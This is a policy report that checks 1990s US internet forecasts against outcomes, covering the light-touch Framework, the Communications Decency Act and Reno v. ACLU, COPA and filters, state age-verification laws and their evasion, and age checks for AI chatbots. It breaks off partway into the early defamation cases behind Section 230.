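# What the internet policy debates of the 1990s predicted, what they missed, and what they imply for frontier AI

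## The internet of the 1990s and how its forecasts can be checked

Between 1993 and 2000 the United States wrote its first rules for the commercial internet. Congress, the Clinton administration, police and intelligence agencies, companies and civil-liberties groups fought over pornography, encryption, privacy, taxes and control of the network. They argued largely by predicting what would happen if a law passed or failed. The policy that came to dominate is now called "light touch". Under it, companies lead, general law covers most problems, and government adds special rules only when a need has been shown.

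People are now having the same arguments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Some say light regulation made the American internet succeed and should work again for AI. Others blame that policy for much of what went wrong online. Both positions depend on what people in the 1990s predicted and how those predictions turned out.

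### A small network opens to business

The internet began as a government project. The Defense Department's ARPANET linked its first four computers in 1969. In 1986 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched NSFNET to connect academics to its supercomputer centres. NSFNET became the country's main trunk line, or backbone. According to the NSF's *Birth of the Commercial Internet*, NSFNET grew from about 2,000 connected computers in 1986 to more than 2 million by 1993.

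The NSFNET backbone was at first closed to ordinary business. The NSFNET (1992) acceptable use policy reserved it for open research and education, and company laboratories could use it only for open scholarly work. Sources disagree on when commercial traffic was first allowed. An NSF web page gives March 1991, but Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, pointed to significant changes in both 1991 and 1992. NSF shut the backbone down at midnight on 30 April 1995, and a programme director explained in the National Science Foundation's *NSFNET Program takes next steps in advancing networking* (1995) that commercial firms now sold the same services. NSF continued to subsidise regional research networks for four more years, with the subsidy falling from 100 per cent to 25 per cent.

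Most home users went online through a modem that dialed a provider over an ordinary telephone line. In October 1996, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,003 online users. The most common modem speed was 28,800 bits per second, at which a one-megabyte file takes more than four and a half minutes to download. About 29 per cent of these users subscribed to one company, America Online. The users surveyed were richer than the general public, and 58 per cent were men. Nearly three in four had tried the World Wide Web, up from 21 per cent in June 1995.

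The network was still small when the big policy choices began. FRED's *Internet users for the United States*, a World Bank series, gives 2.3 users per 100 people in 1993, 16.4 in 1996 and 43.1 in 2000. Pew's surveys of adults give higher figures. *The Internet Circa 1998* (Fox, 2007) gives 23 per cent for 1996 and 41 per cent for 1998, and *US Internet adoption steady as 'digital gaps' persist* (2015) reports Pew's figure of 52 per cent for 2000.

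Alliances over regulation shifted from one dispute to the next. Simon (1998), in *Present at the Creation*, an essay by a retired IBM executive, lists six live disputes. Businesses and civil-liberties groups both opposed the FBI, which wanted limits on encryption or a way for investigators to get around it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking service, sided with the FBI. But businesses and civil-liberties groups could disagree about who should build and own the network and who could use it to offer services. The long-distance telephone companies wanted private firms like themselves to build and own any new network, according to a 1993 New York Times article that Elon University later excerpted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, wanted an "open platform" on which anyone could offer a service, which would have suited start-ups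 that owned no wires. In a press release, EFF (1993) announced that Vice President Al Gore had adopted that view.

### From a public highway to private leadership

In December 1992, as vice president-elect, Gore told an economic summit in Little Rock that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them over to private companies. His model was the interstate highway system, which his father had championed in the Senate. In July 1997 the Clinton administration issued *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the work of presidential adviser Ira Magaziner, which put the private sector in charge. Simon calls the change "an extraordinary turnabout" and says that the Web grew explosively in about 1994 and the government could not keep up.

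The turn came earlier and more gradually than that. During the 1992 campaign, Gore had already hedged, telling the Washington Post, in an interview that Elon University reproduces, that government would supply "missing links" where the market ignored them. By September 1993, the administration's plan for a "national information infrastructure", *The Promise of the NII*, had the private sector leading deployment. The plan compared more than $50 billion a year in private telecommunications investment with $1–2 billion in federal money. In December 1993, in the White House's *Remarks by the Vice President at the National Press Club Newsmaker Luncheon* (1993), Gore said that private firms would be the main builders and funders of the new highways. The White House had kept a publicly built network as a stated aim for about nine months, and dropped it before the boom that Simon offers as the reason.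 Cost looks like a better explanation, because the New York Times, in a passage that Elon University preserves, put the price of a fast network to every home at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The role of rules changed more slowly. Gore opened the December 1993 speech with the Titanic, whose distress calls went unheard partly because no law required wireless operators on other ships to stay awake. He then gave five principles: private investment, competition, open access to the network, universal service for rich and poor alike, and flexibility. The NTIA's *The Global Information Infrastructure* records that open access was still on the list he took to an international conference in Buenos Aires in March 1994. Neither open access nor universal service is among the five principles of the draft Framework of December 1996. Congress had passed a large telecommunications law in the meantime,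 and regulators were soon subsidising internet connections for schools and libraries, so these duties may have moved into telephone law rather than vanished.

In 1993 the "information superhighway" meant a fibre-optic network that had not yet been built. Gore called the existing internet a "prototype" for it. Forecasts about the highway, such as those about its interactive television and enormous cost, therefore do not automatically count as forecasts about the internet.

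### The Framework's five principles

Magaziner wrote the Framework in public. He told Harris, in *Ira Magaziner*, that the document went through 18 drafts, which his team posted online, and that it took in 50 to 70 changes that readers suggested. The final text, from the White House (1997), rests on five principles:

1. The private sector should lead. Governments should encourage industry to regulate itself "wherever appropriate".
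2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce, including new and unnecessary regulations, taxes and tariffs.
3. Where government must act, it should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. Legitimate purposes include ensuring competition, preventing fraud, and protecting privacy and intellectual property.
4. Governments should recognise the unique qualities of the internet, and should not assume that the rules for telephones, radio and television fit it.
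5. Governments should support electronic commerce on a global basis, with the same legal principles across state, national and international borders.

The reason, given under the second principle, was that business models had to change at the speed of the technology, so attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially rules written for a specific technology. This forecast was added late in the drafting. The White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1996), the ninth draft, states the five principles without it, and argues only in the passage on electronic payments that fast change makes good policy hard to write. By July 1997 the drafters had extended that argument to online commerce in general and moved self-regulation from the fourth principle to the first.

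Magaziner gave Harris a separate argument about market structure. Government had regulated broadcasting because airwaves were scarce, and telephony because the cost of the wires produced natural monopolies. Magaziner argued that neither reason applied to the internet, which had almost unlimited capacity and an almost unlimited number of sellers. But even if rules become outdated quickly, a few firms might still come to dominate the market, and the case for leaving it alone would then be much weaker than he supposed.

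The light-touch approach still relied on some law. The Framework called for stronger copyright treaties and for a uniform commercial code that would make electronic contracts valid everywhere. In the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents' *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), President Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow the principles and gave them 13 tasks, several with a 12-month deadline. The order bound the executive branch but not Congress, the courts or the states.

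Some legal terms recur in every dispute of the period. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means paying damages. Congress can limit it with an immunity, which stops a lawsuit whatever the company knew or did, or with a safe harbour, which protects a company only while it meets stated conditions. Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes and enforces on itself, with government watching. Simon reports that companies at first took the term as permission to carry on building products, while officials expected them to take over the policing of privacy and pornography. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Framework called for uniform rules across state lines, but in commercial law and taxation it asked the states to agree on them and did not propose that Congress impose them.

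| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1993 | Clinton announces a review of federal encryption policy |
| December 1993 | Gore commits the administration to a privately built network |
| April 1995 | NSF shuts down its public backbone |
| February 1996 | The Telecommunications Act becomes law, with the Communications Decency Act and Section 230 inside it |
| June 1997 | The Supreme Court strikes down the Decency Act's ban on indecent material |
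| July 1997 | The White House publishes the Framework |
| May 1998 | World Trade Organization members agree a temporary moratorium on duties on electronic transmissions |
| October 1998 | Clinton signs the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a three-year moratorium, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act |
| January 2000 | The Commerce Department relaxes export controls on encryption |
| June 2000 | Clinton signs a law on electronic signatures |

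Congress's researchers kept a running list of open questions about the internet. *Internet* (Smith, Griffith and colleagues, 1998) listed six, with encryption first. An update just over two years later, also titled *Internet* (Smith, Moteff and colleagues, 2001), put privacy first.

### What it takes to check a forecast

Gore's 1993 speech contains an easy case. When AT&T sold its first cellular phone, he told his audience, the company predicted 900,000 of them in the United States by 2000; there were already 13 million. We know who made the forecast, roughly when, and what number would have made it right, and it depended on no other event. It failed. (A careful historian would still want AT&T's own figures, since Gore was telling the story to make a point.)

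Few policy forecasts are that easy to check. Even a numerical forecast depends on definitions. "Half of Americans will be online by 2000" would be right by Pew's count of adults and wrong by the World Bank's count of the whole population. Most policy forecasts are also conditional. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, whose work influenced policymakers of the 1990s according to Anderson's *Why Predictions Matter*, warned that regulators who interfered with the new networks would delay a good future. If regulators mostly hold back, nobody can observe whether interference would have caused the delay. The best substitute is a comparison with a country, state or industry that chose differently, but such comparisons rarely isolate the effect of regulation. In Simon's example, Singapore's government censored online material and registered website operators while also pushing to wire every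 home with broadband by 2000.

This report gives each forecast one of four verdicts. A forecast is *borne out* if what it described happened at about the time and scale stated. It is *partly borne out* if a separable part came true, or if the whole came true late or on a different scale. It *failed* if it had a fair chance to come true and did not. It is *untestable* if it was too vague to be shown wrong, or if it depended on a condition that was never met and no good comparison exists. An untestable forecast can still be right, as Pool's may well have been.

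Advocates often state their goals as predictions. Gore told the Press Club that any person who wanted information would be able to choose among competing providers at reasonable prices. He said this was what the future "will look like in, say, 10 or 15 years", and in his next sentence called it "the future we must create". A goal cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can, so checking such a statement means setting aside the "must" and looking for a claim about the world. Gore's testable claim was that the new services would reach about the same share of families as had telephones, 93 or 94 per cent, in a marketplace 10 to 15 years away, though he stated it as something he wanted. FRED's series shows 62 internet users per 100 people in 2003 and 74 in 2008, and does not pass 93 until 2023. The comparison is rough because users are not families. Read as a forecast, Gore's goal was partly borne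 out, since use did reach that level, but some 15 years later than he had proposed.

Other forecasts were meant to prevent the outcome they described. The Framework warned that many nations, looking for revenue, might put tariffs on electronic commerce. Clinton's memorandum gave the trade representative 12 months to secure an agreement against them, and *The Clinton Presidency*, a White House summary of the administration's record, lists the resulting moratorium among its achievements. An absence of such tariffs in 1999 would not show that the warning was wrong, because the warning was issued to prevent them, nor would it show that they had been coming. The warning is therefore best judged untestable. Magaziner's remark to Harris that, without good industry codes on privacy, there would be "tremendous pressure on us to legislate" is the same kind of forecast.

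How a forecast is judged also depends on which quotations are chosen and when. Simon quotes accurately in pairing 1992 with 1997, but the pairing misleads because it leaves out everything Gore said in 1993. John Gibbons, Clinton's science adviser, declared that "information highways will revolutionize the way Americans work, learn, shop, and live". The Wilson Quarterly's *In Search of The Cybermarket* quoted the line as an example of hype in 1994, just after several of the big cable and telephone deals had collapsed. A reader today would say it came true, and might not notice that it gives no date or measure for checking it.

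### The Elon database

The largest collection of such statements is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 predictions made by about 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. Janna Anderson, an Elon professor, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates and funding from Elon and Pew. It appears to be the best source for finding out what people said and in what context.

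It is much weaker as a sample. The team began with 200 "Internet personalities" picked from books, papers and websites, which biases the search towards people whom later writers remembered. They then read through nearly 500 publications. "We took anything we saw", Elon University explains in its notes on method, where it also concedes that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who both wrote predictive books, appear too often. Many of the quotations had already passed through a reporter and an editor. The compilers did not score anything for accuracy because they judged that 2003 was too soon.

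Individual records need checking too. One Elon University entry credits the long-distance telephone companies with the view that government should build the data highway. The passage it quotes attributes that view to Gore and says AT&T's chief executive disagreed. The view is also a recommendation rather than a prediction. Some dates look like placeholders. For example, Elon University files an article about the Clinton–Gore ticket under 1 January 1992, months before Clinton chose Gore as his running mate. The database is useful for finding forecasts, but a tally of its entries is poor evidence for a claim such as "most experts expected X", because it mainly reflects whom the compilers looked for. The collection also stops in 1995, before Congress passed the Decency Act or Magaziner began writing the Framework, so predictions about those measures have to come from hearings, court papers and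 the press of the time.

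## The Communications Decency Act and the protection of children online

Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, introduced the Communications Decency Act (CDA) on 1 February 1995. It was Congress's first attempt to control what people published on the internet. Supporters expected pornography to drive families off the internet. Opponents expected the law to silence lawful speech among adults, and thought that parents with the right software could protect children better than prosecutors could. Both sides had to defend these forecasts in court, so their reasoning is unusually well documented.

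### What Exon's bill made criminal

The CDA created two offences, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). One was knowingly sending an "obscene or indecent" message to anyone under 18. The other was knowingly sending or displaying to a minor anything that showed or described sexual or excretory activities or organs in a way that was "patently offensive" by community standards. Each violation carried up to two years in prison. Speakers had a defence if they took effective, good-faith steps to keep minors out, or required a credit card or adult identification number.

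Most of the dispute was over the word "indecent". Obscene material has no constitutional protection in the United States, and the law already banned it. To count as obscene, a work must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, be patently offensive and lack serious value. Indecent material does not meet that test, and adults have a right to it.

Exon's main exhibit was a blue binder of pictures printed from the internet, which he invited other senators to look through. According to EFF's chronology of the bill, the Senate passed the wider telecommunications measure, which by then included Exon's text, by 81 votes to 18 on 15 June 1995.

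Statistics arrived only after that vote. Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of online pornography in the Georgetown Law Journal, and *Time* made it the cover story of its issue of 3 July 1995. *Time* reported that Rimm's team had surveyed 917,410 sexually explicit pictures, stories and film clips. It also reported that 83.5 per cent of the pictures in the Usenet newsgroups that stored images were pornographic. (Usenet was a worldwide system of public discussion boards.)

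Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, two Vanderbilt University professors, published a rebuttal within days. Most of the 917,410 items came from adult bulletin boards, private dial-up services that charged by credit card and were not part of the internet. The 83.5 per cent covered only newsgroups devoted to images. Rimm's own figures put pornographic images at about 3 per cent of Usenet messages, and Usenet at 11.5 per cent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives about a third of one per cent, which is probably too low because picture files are much larger than text messages, but is still far below 83.5 per cent. Three weeks after its first article, *Time* acknowledged the criticism in a second. Hoffman later testified against the CDA, as she noted in *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman*, her statement to the court that heard the challenge to the law's successor.

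The Rimm study therefore cannot explain the Senate vote, though Senator Charles Grassley cited it on the floor soon afterwards and it may have helped the CDA survive the months of negotiation that followed. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden had meanwhile offered an alternative that encouraged online services to do their own policing, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4. Congress kept both the CDA and the Cox–Wyden text, which became Section 230 and shields services from liability for what users post. President Clinton signed the package on 8 February 1996, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the same day, according to EFF.

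### The rival forecasts

The government told the Supreme Court that it had an interest in the internet's growth as well as in protecting children. It argued that the free availability of indecent material was driving away "countless citizens" who feared exposing themselves or their children to it. Government lawyers had not made this argument in the trial court, so nobody had tested it with witnesses.

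The opponents' first forecast was that the CDA would suppress lawful speech. In its February 1997 brief, the Citizens Internet Empowerment Coalition, an alliance of technology companies and libraries, argued that the law "effectively bans constitutionally protected speech among adults" and would do little to keep indecent material from minors. The worried speakers named as plaintiffs in the ACLU's complaint included Planned Parenthood, Human Rights Watch, the Critical Path AIDS Project, Stop Prisoner Rape and the publisher of a website called The Safer Sex Page. These plaintiffs all discussed sex in plain words but did not sell pornography.

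Their second forecast was about technology. In its proposed findings of fact, the ACLU named three programs that parents could already buy, SurfWatch, CyberPatrol and Net Nanny, and said that existing screening methods "can be highly effective". The trial judges found, more cautiously, that a "reasonably effective" method for parents would "soon be widely available".

### How the Court decided Reno v. ACLU

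The Supreme Court's ruling of 26 June 1997 began with the trial court's findings. About 40 million people used the internet in 1996. Users seldom came across sexual material by accident, because titles and warnings came first, and one witness said the "odds are slim" that they would. Nobody could tell the age of a person reading email, a newsgroup or a chat room. A website could ask for a credit card, but only as part of a sale, and most non-commercial speakers could not have afforded to check ages.

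The Court then held that the internet was entitled to full First Amendment protection. It had allowed tighter rules for broadcasting because of that medium's long history of regulation, the scarcity of frequencies and the way broadcasts intrude into the home, but it found that none of those reasons applied online.

The Court next turned to the law's vagueness. The CDA used two phrases, "indecent" and "patently offensive", and defined neither. The Court asked whether a speaker could be confident that a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape would be lawful. The government replied that "patently offensive" came from the Court's own test for obscenity, but that test has three parts, and the other two keep it narrow. Because violators could go to prison, speakers would probably stay silent when in doubt.

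The decisive question was whether less restrictive means were available. A law that burdens adults' speech to protect children fails if a less restrictive method would work at least as well, and the government has to prove that none would. The CDA burdened adults heavily. In a chat group of a hundred people, at least one is likely to be a minor, so a speaker who knew this would commit a crime by sending the group an indecent message. The Court pointed to alternatives such as parental software that was expected to become available, labelling indecent material, and exempting work of artistic or educational value. Congress had made no detailed findings on any of them. The statutory defences did not help the government either. It said that speakers could label their messages for software to block, but no such software existed. Buckwalter, one of the three trial judges, had likewise concluded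 that current technology could not give most speakers a safe harbour.

Finally, the Court rejected the government's forecast that indecent material would slow the internet's growth. In the opinion, as reprinted in Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Court called the argument "singularly unpersuasive" because the network's expansion had been "phenomenal". That growth was good evidence against a mass flight but weaker evidence against a smaller effect, since a network can grow quickly while some worried parents stay away. The later record supports the Court. The CDA's ban on indecency never took effect, and the share of Americans online still more than doubled between 1996 and 2000.

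The Court also repeated a forecast that 200 million people would be online by 1999. Brookings' *Twenty years after Reno v. ACLU, the long arc of internet history* (2017) compares this with the 287 million Americans online in 2017, but the forecast was for the whole world. Common estimates of the worldwide total in 1999 range from about 250 million to 280 million, so the actual number slightly exceeded the forecast.

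The opponents' forecast about adult speech cannot be tested, because the courts blocked the law before prosecutors could use it. Seven justices joined the majority opinion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with most of the result. She described the CDA as an attempt to create "adult zones" online, but wrote that such zones could be constitutional if Congress drew them properly.

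### The Child Online Protection Act and the record of filters

Congress tried again in October 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA). It covered only commercial publishers on the Web, and only material "harmful to minors", a term that Congress modelled on the obscenity test. As under the Communications Decency Act, checking a visitor's age was a defence. A federal judge in Philadelphia blocked the law in February 1999, before it took effect, and the case went to the Supreme Court twice.

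COPA returned to the Supreme Court in 2004, and the prediction about filters decided the case. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the law was probably unconstitutional because filters were less restrictive and might well work better. A filter can block a foreign site, which an American prosecutor cannot easily reach, and one witness had estimated that 40 per cent of the harmful material came from abroad. The government never enforced the law, which the Philadelphia judge struck down for good in 2007 after a full trial. An appeals court agreed in 2008, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again in January 2009.

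Richardson and colleagues tested several filters in a 2002 study in the medical journal *JAMA* and found that stricter settings blocked slightly more pornography but far more health information. At the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked 87 per cent of the pornography and 1.4 per cent of the health pages. At the most restrictive settings, they blocked 91 per cent of the pornography and 24 per cent of the health pages. Judges considered the same trade-off when they reviewed a law that required libraries to install filters. Becker (2002), in *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling*, found against the government, but the Supreme Court upheld the law a year later. The Justice Department was therefore defending filters in libraries while arguing that they were inadequate in homes.

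The forecast was less accurate about the use of filters. Pew found in 2005 that 54 per cent of internet-connected families with teenagers used a filter, up from 41 per cent in 2000. In a 2016 Pew report, only 39 per cent of parents of teenagers said they used parental controls to block, filter or monitor their children's online activity. The survey questions differed, so the decline may not be real, but many families clearly did not use filters. Even where families had them, the benefit was hard to detect. Przybylski and Nash, two Oxford researchers, estimated in 2018 that between 17 and 77 households would have to use filters to keep one adolescent from seeing sexual material.

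Britain is a useful comparison because its large internet providers began offering network-level filters to all home customers in 2013. City, University of London's *Four in five UK 16- and 17-year-olds have seen online pornography* (2021) found that most of that age group had still seen pornography, and that 46 per cent had used the Tor browser or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a user is connecting from.

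The forecast about filters was partly right. Reasonably effective software became widely available, as the trial judges expected. But the ACLU's larger argument also depended on parents using the software and children not getting around it, and those conditions mostly weren't met. Smartphones made them harder to meet, since a filter on the family computer doesn't cover a phone on another network. The R Street Institute's *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways* still argues for parental filters, recommending them on personal devices partly because they work on foreign sites.

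### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

In 2023, Texas passed H.B. 1181, which requires commercial websites to check each visitor's age if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites must use government identification or transaction records, such as mortgage records. A trade association for the pornography industry sued and lost 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

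The outcome depended on how closely judges should examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest, and laws almost always fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and it can survive even if a less restrictive method exists. Under rational-basis review, nearly any sensible reason for the law is enough. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny, the appeals court applied rational-basis review, and the Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny.

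Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it. Shops already ask for identification, and he wrote that a website operator has more need to ask because it "cannot look at its visitors and estimate their ages" (quoted in the ABA Journal). He concluded that the burden on adults was incidental, because their right to the material does not include a right to avoid proving their age.

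Thomas also argued that the internet had changed greatly since the earlier cases. In 1999 two in five American households had internet access, mostly by dial-up. By 2024, 95 per cent of teenagers had access to a smartphone. Online pornography in the 1990s consisted mostly of still images, but in 2019 Pornhub, one of the largest pornography sites, published 1.36 million hours of new video.

These changes explain why the Court was willing to revisit the issue, but differences between the laws mattered at least as much. Age checks on commercial pornography sites were already feasible in 1997, and the Court said so then.

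| | CDA (1996) | COPA (1998) | Texas H.B. 1181 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who sends or posts | Commercial web publishers | Commercial sites with over one-third sexual material |
| Material covered | "Indecent" or "patently offensive" | Harmful to minors | Harmful to minors |
| Role of age checks | A defence after prosecution begins | A defence after prosecution begins | A duty; the state must prove a breach |
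| Penalty | Up to two years in prison | Up to six months in prison and fines | Civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access |
| Standard and result | Strict scrutiny; struck down | Strict scrutiny; struck down | Intermediate scrutiny; upheld |

The pornography companies again pointed to filters, an argument that had succeeded in 2004 but no longer mattered. The Court did not find that filters had failed. Thomas wrote that intermediate scrutiny did not require Texas to choose them even if they worked equally well or better.

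Justice Elena Kagan dissented on narrow grounds. She agreed that states have a compelling interest and wrote that the Texas law "might well pass" strict scrutiny. She objected that the Court had asked in four earlier cases whether a less restrictive option existed, and that Texas should have to answer the same question. Eidelman, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, also calls the decision a departure from *Reno*. The majority answers that the earlier laws were bans, while the Texas law is only a hurdle. This distinction is strongest as a description of how COPA was written, since a prosecutor could charge a publisher who had checked every visitor's age. It is less convincing as a description of COPA's effect on readers, since adults could still view the material once they had proved their age.

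### Age-verification laws in late 2026

Louisiana's age-verification law for pornography sites, the first of the current kind, took effect in January 2023. AVPA's *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by the trade body for companies that sell age checks, counts at least 27 states with such laws as of September 2026. State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)* (2026) confirmed the same 27 on 23 November and notes that Wisconsin's governor vetoed a bill. West Virginia and Iowa joined this summer. Missouri replaced its attorney general's rules with a statute on 28 August. Pornhub had already left the state because of the rules, according to Kellogg's *Age verification law for porn sites now in effect in Missouri* (2026).

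Pornhub has done the same in many other states, which makes the laws' effects easier to measure. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states that had passed laws with a weighted blend of states that had not. Three months after passage, searches for the largest complying site had fallen by 51 per cent. A later version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, reports that searches rose by 48.1 per cent for a major non-complying site and by 23.6 per cent for VPNs. Searches indicate interest but don't measure how much people watched.

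*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses better data, from a panel that records individuals' browsing, and finds that total time on adult sites fell by about 10 per cent. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites, 50 had been on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, about 10 stopped, 10 moved to non-complying sites and 30 continued through VPNs, so about four-fifths of the viewing that the restrictions should have stopped carried on.

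The finding covers overall viewing, but a child without a credit card or a VPN may respond differently from an adult. It also reflects big sites blocking a whole state rather than checking ages and letting adults in. The withdrawals support a modest version of the 1996 forecast about adult speech, because adults in those states lost lawful access to the biggest sites unless they used a VPN. The health and support groups that sued over the CDA face no comparable threat from these laws, since few of them run websites where a third of the material is pornography.

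Lawmakers are now responding to evasion of age checks with further rules. Utah added VPN provisions in May 2026, which opponents are challenging in court. It also added a 2 per cent tax, which began in October. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments trying to make age checks effective will be tempted to ban VPNs, which many employers rely on, or to restrict open-source operating systems.

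State laws are also extending beyond pornography. Three California laws that affect social media are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and New York regulations at about the same time, according to Alajaji's *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (2026). *The ABCs of Age Verification in the United States* (2026), from the app-industry group ACT, counts at least 50 state bills that would put age checks in app stores. Australia has gone furthest, barring under-16s since December 2025 from holding accounts on ten platforms, with fines of up to A$49.5 million (Techdirt, *age verification*). The wider state laws remain in doubt after *Paxton*, because most of what appears on social media is lawful for minors to see. National Law Review's *States Push Forward with Kids Protection Laws, But Courts Push Back* (2026) reports that opponents have challenged most of the state laws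 on free-speech grounds and that some of the laws are surviving.

### The harms that the 1990s argument left out

Both sides in *Reno* thought of the danger as a child looking at harmful material, which was incomplete even for pornography because children also came across it unintentionally. In a national survey in 2000, one in four internet users aged 10 to 17 said that in the past year they had come across sexual pictures they did not want to see. The odds of an accident on any one visit may well have been slim, as the trial court found, but children made many visits.

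The bigger omission was harm from other people and from the design of the services. The 1996 telecommunications law did make it a federal crime to use the network to entice a minor into sexual activity, and that provision is still in force. But hardly anyone argued about it, and it played no part in *Reno*.

The evidence on strangers is more complicated than the usual warnings suggest. Jones, Mitchell and Finkelhor, who repeated the 2000 survey twice, found in 2012 that the share of young people reporting unwanted sexual solicitations had fallen from 19 per cent in 2000 to 9 per cent in 2010, while the share reporting online harassment had risen from 6 to 11 per cent. In a study published in 2022, Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn asked 2,639 young adults about their childhoods, and 15.6 per cent described some form of online sexual abuse. Most offenders were dating partners, friends or acquaintances,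 and website age checks would have stopped few of them.

Estimates of online bullying depend heavily on the question asked. Pew found in 2022 that 46 per cent of teenagers had ever experienced at least one of six kinds, including name-calling. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asks high-school students whether anyone has bullied them electronically in the past year, and about 16 per cent said yes in both 2011 and 2023. The best long-running data therefore suggest that online bullying is common but has not obviously grown.

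Sexual extortion did grow. An offender typically poses as a girl, persuades a teenage boy to send a nude picture and then demands money. The FBI received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023, and linked at least 20 suicides to them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children counted about 187,000 reports of online enticement of all kinds in 2023 and 546,000 in 2024. Part of the increase came from a 2024 law that required companies to report enticement, so enticement itself grew less than the number of reports.

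Researchers disagree most about compulsive use. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Xiao and colleagues may have found a reason for the disagreement. They followed about 4,300 American children and reported in 2025 that total screen time did not predict later suicidal behaviour, but that high or rising addictive use, such as feeling unable to stop, was associated with two to three times the risk. Distress could still be causing the compulsive use. Juries have been readier than researchers to assign blame. MultiState describes a recent California verdict that Meta and Google deliberately designed addictive features.

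### Age checks for AI chatbots

Chatbots combine several of these harms, because one product can produce sexual material, hold a long private conversation and encourage heavy use. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found in 2025 that 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, meaning a chatbot used for company or role-play.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots but does not require age checks. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. These duties do not apply if the company does not know the user's age. California's AB 1043, due in January 2027, partly closes that gap. It requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age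 bracket to apps, but users do not have to show identification. North Dakota adopted a similar rule in August 2026 and also requires websites and apps to block mature content for users under 18. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter federal rule that would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and keep minors off AI companions.

The White House took a milder position in its March 2026 legislative framework for AI. It asked Congress to require commercially reasonable, privacy-protective "age assurance" from AI services that minors are likely to use. Its example was parental attestation, in which a parent vouches for the child's age. That is much weaker than the identification Texas demands from pornography sites, and it depends on parents, as filters did.

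A strict age check for chatbots would also be harder to defend in court. *Paxton* concerned material that minors have no right to see, and as Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face Influx of Conflicting Age Verification Laws* points out, the Court did not rule on age verification more broadly. Most conversations with a chatbot are about homework, hobbies or other things a child may lawfully read. The trial court in *Reno* found the same mixture in chat rooms, where nobody could block the indecent part and leave the rest. Unlike a chat-room operator, a chatbot company controls what its system produces, so it can restrict sexual content for users it believes to be young. If that works well enough, a court applying strict scrutiny could treat it as the less restrictive alternative, as the Supreme Court treated filters in 2004.

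## Section 230 and liability for what users post

In 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's ban on indecency but left Section 230 in place. Cox and Wyden had presented this liability shield as a way to get online services to police themselves. By the end of that year, a federal appeals court had read it as also protecting a company that was slow to act after a victim complained. Congress and the courts are now deciding whether AI companies should have similar protection.

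### Why moderation became a legal risk

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. American law traditionally had different rules for publishers and distributors. A newspaper is a publisher. It chooses and edits what it prints, so it can be liable for a reader's letter as if its own staff had written it. A bookshop is a distributor, so it is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the defamatory statement.

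The first important online case was *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (Leisure, 1991). CompuServe carried Rumorville, a newsletter about journalism that an outside firm supplied, and Cubby, a rival, sued over statements in it. The judge ruled for CompuServe. According to the passage reproduced by Internet Library, the judge found that CompuServe had no more editorial control over Rumorville than a library or newsstand has over what it carries. CompuServe could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, and Cubby had no evidence that it did.

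Prodigy, CompuServe's competitor, did try to control what appeared on its bulletin boards. An unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the firm sued for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995) ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. It had advertised itself as a family service, published guidelines, used software to screen messages for offensive language, and given volunteer-style "Board Leaders" a tool for deleting posts. Prodigy had argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. The judge accepted that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops, but held that Prodigy's own choices had made it an exception.

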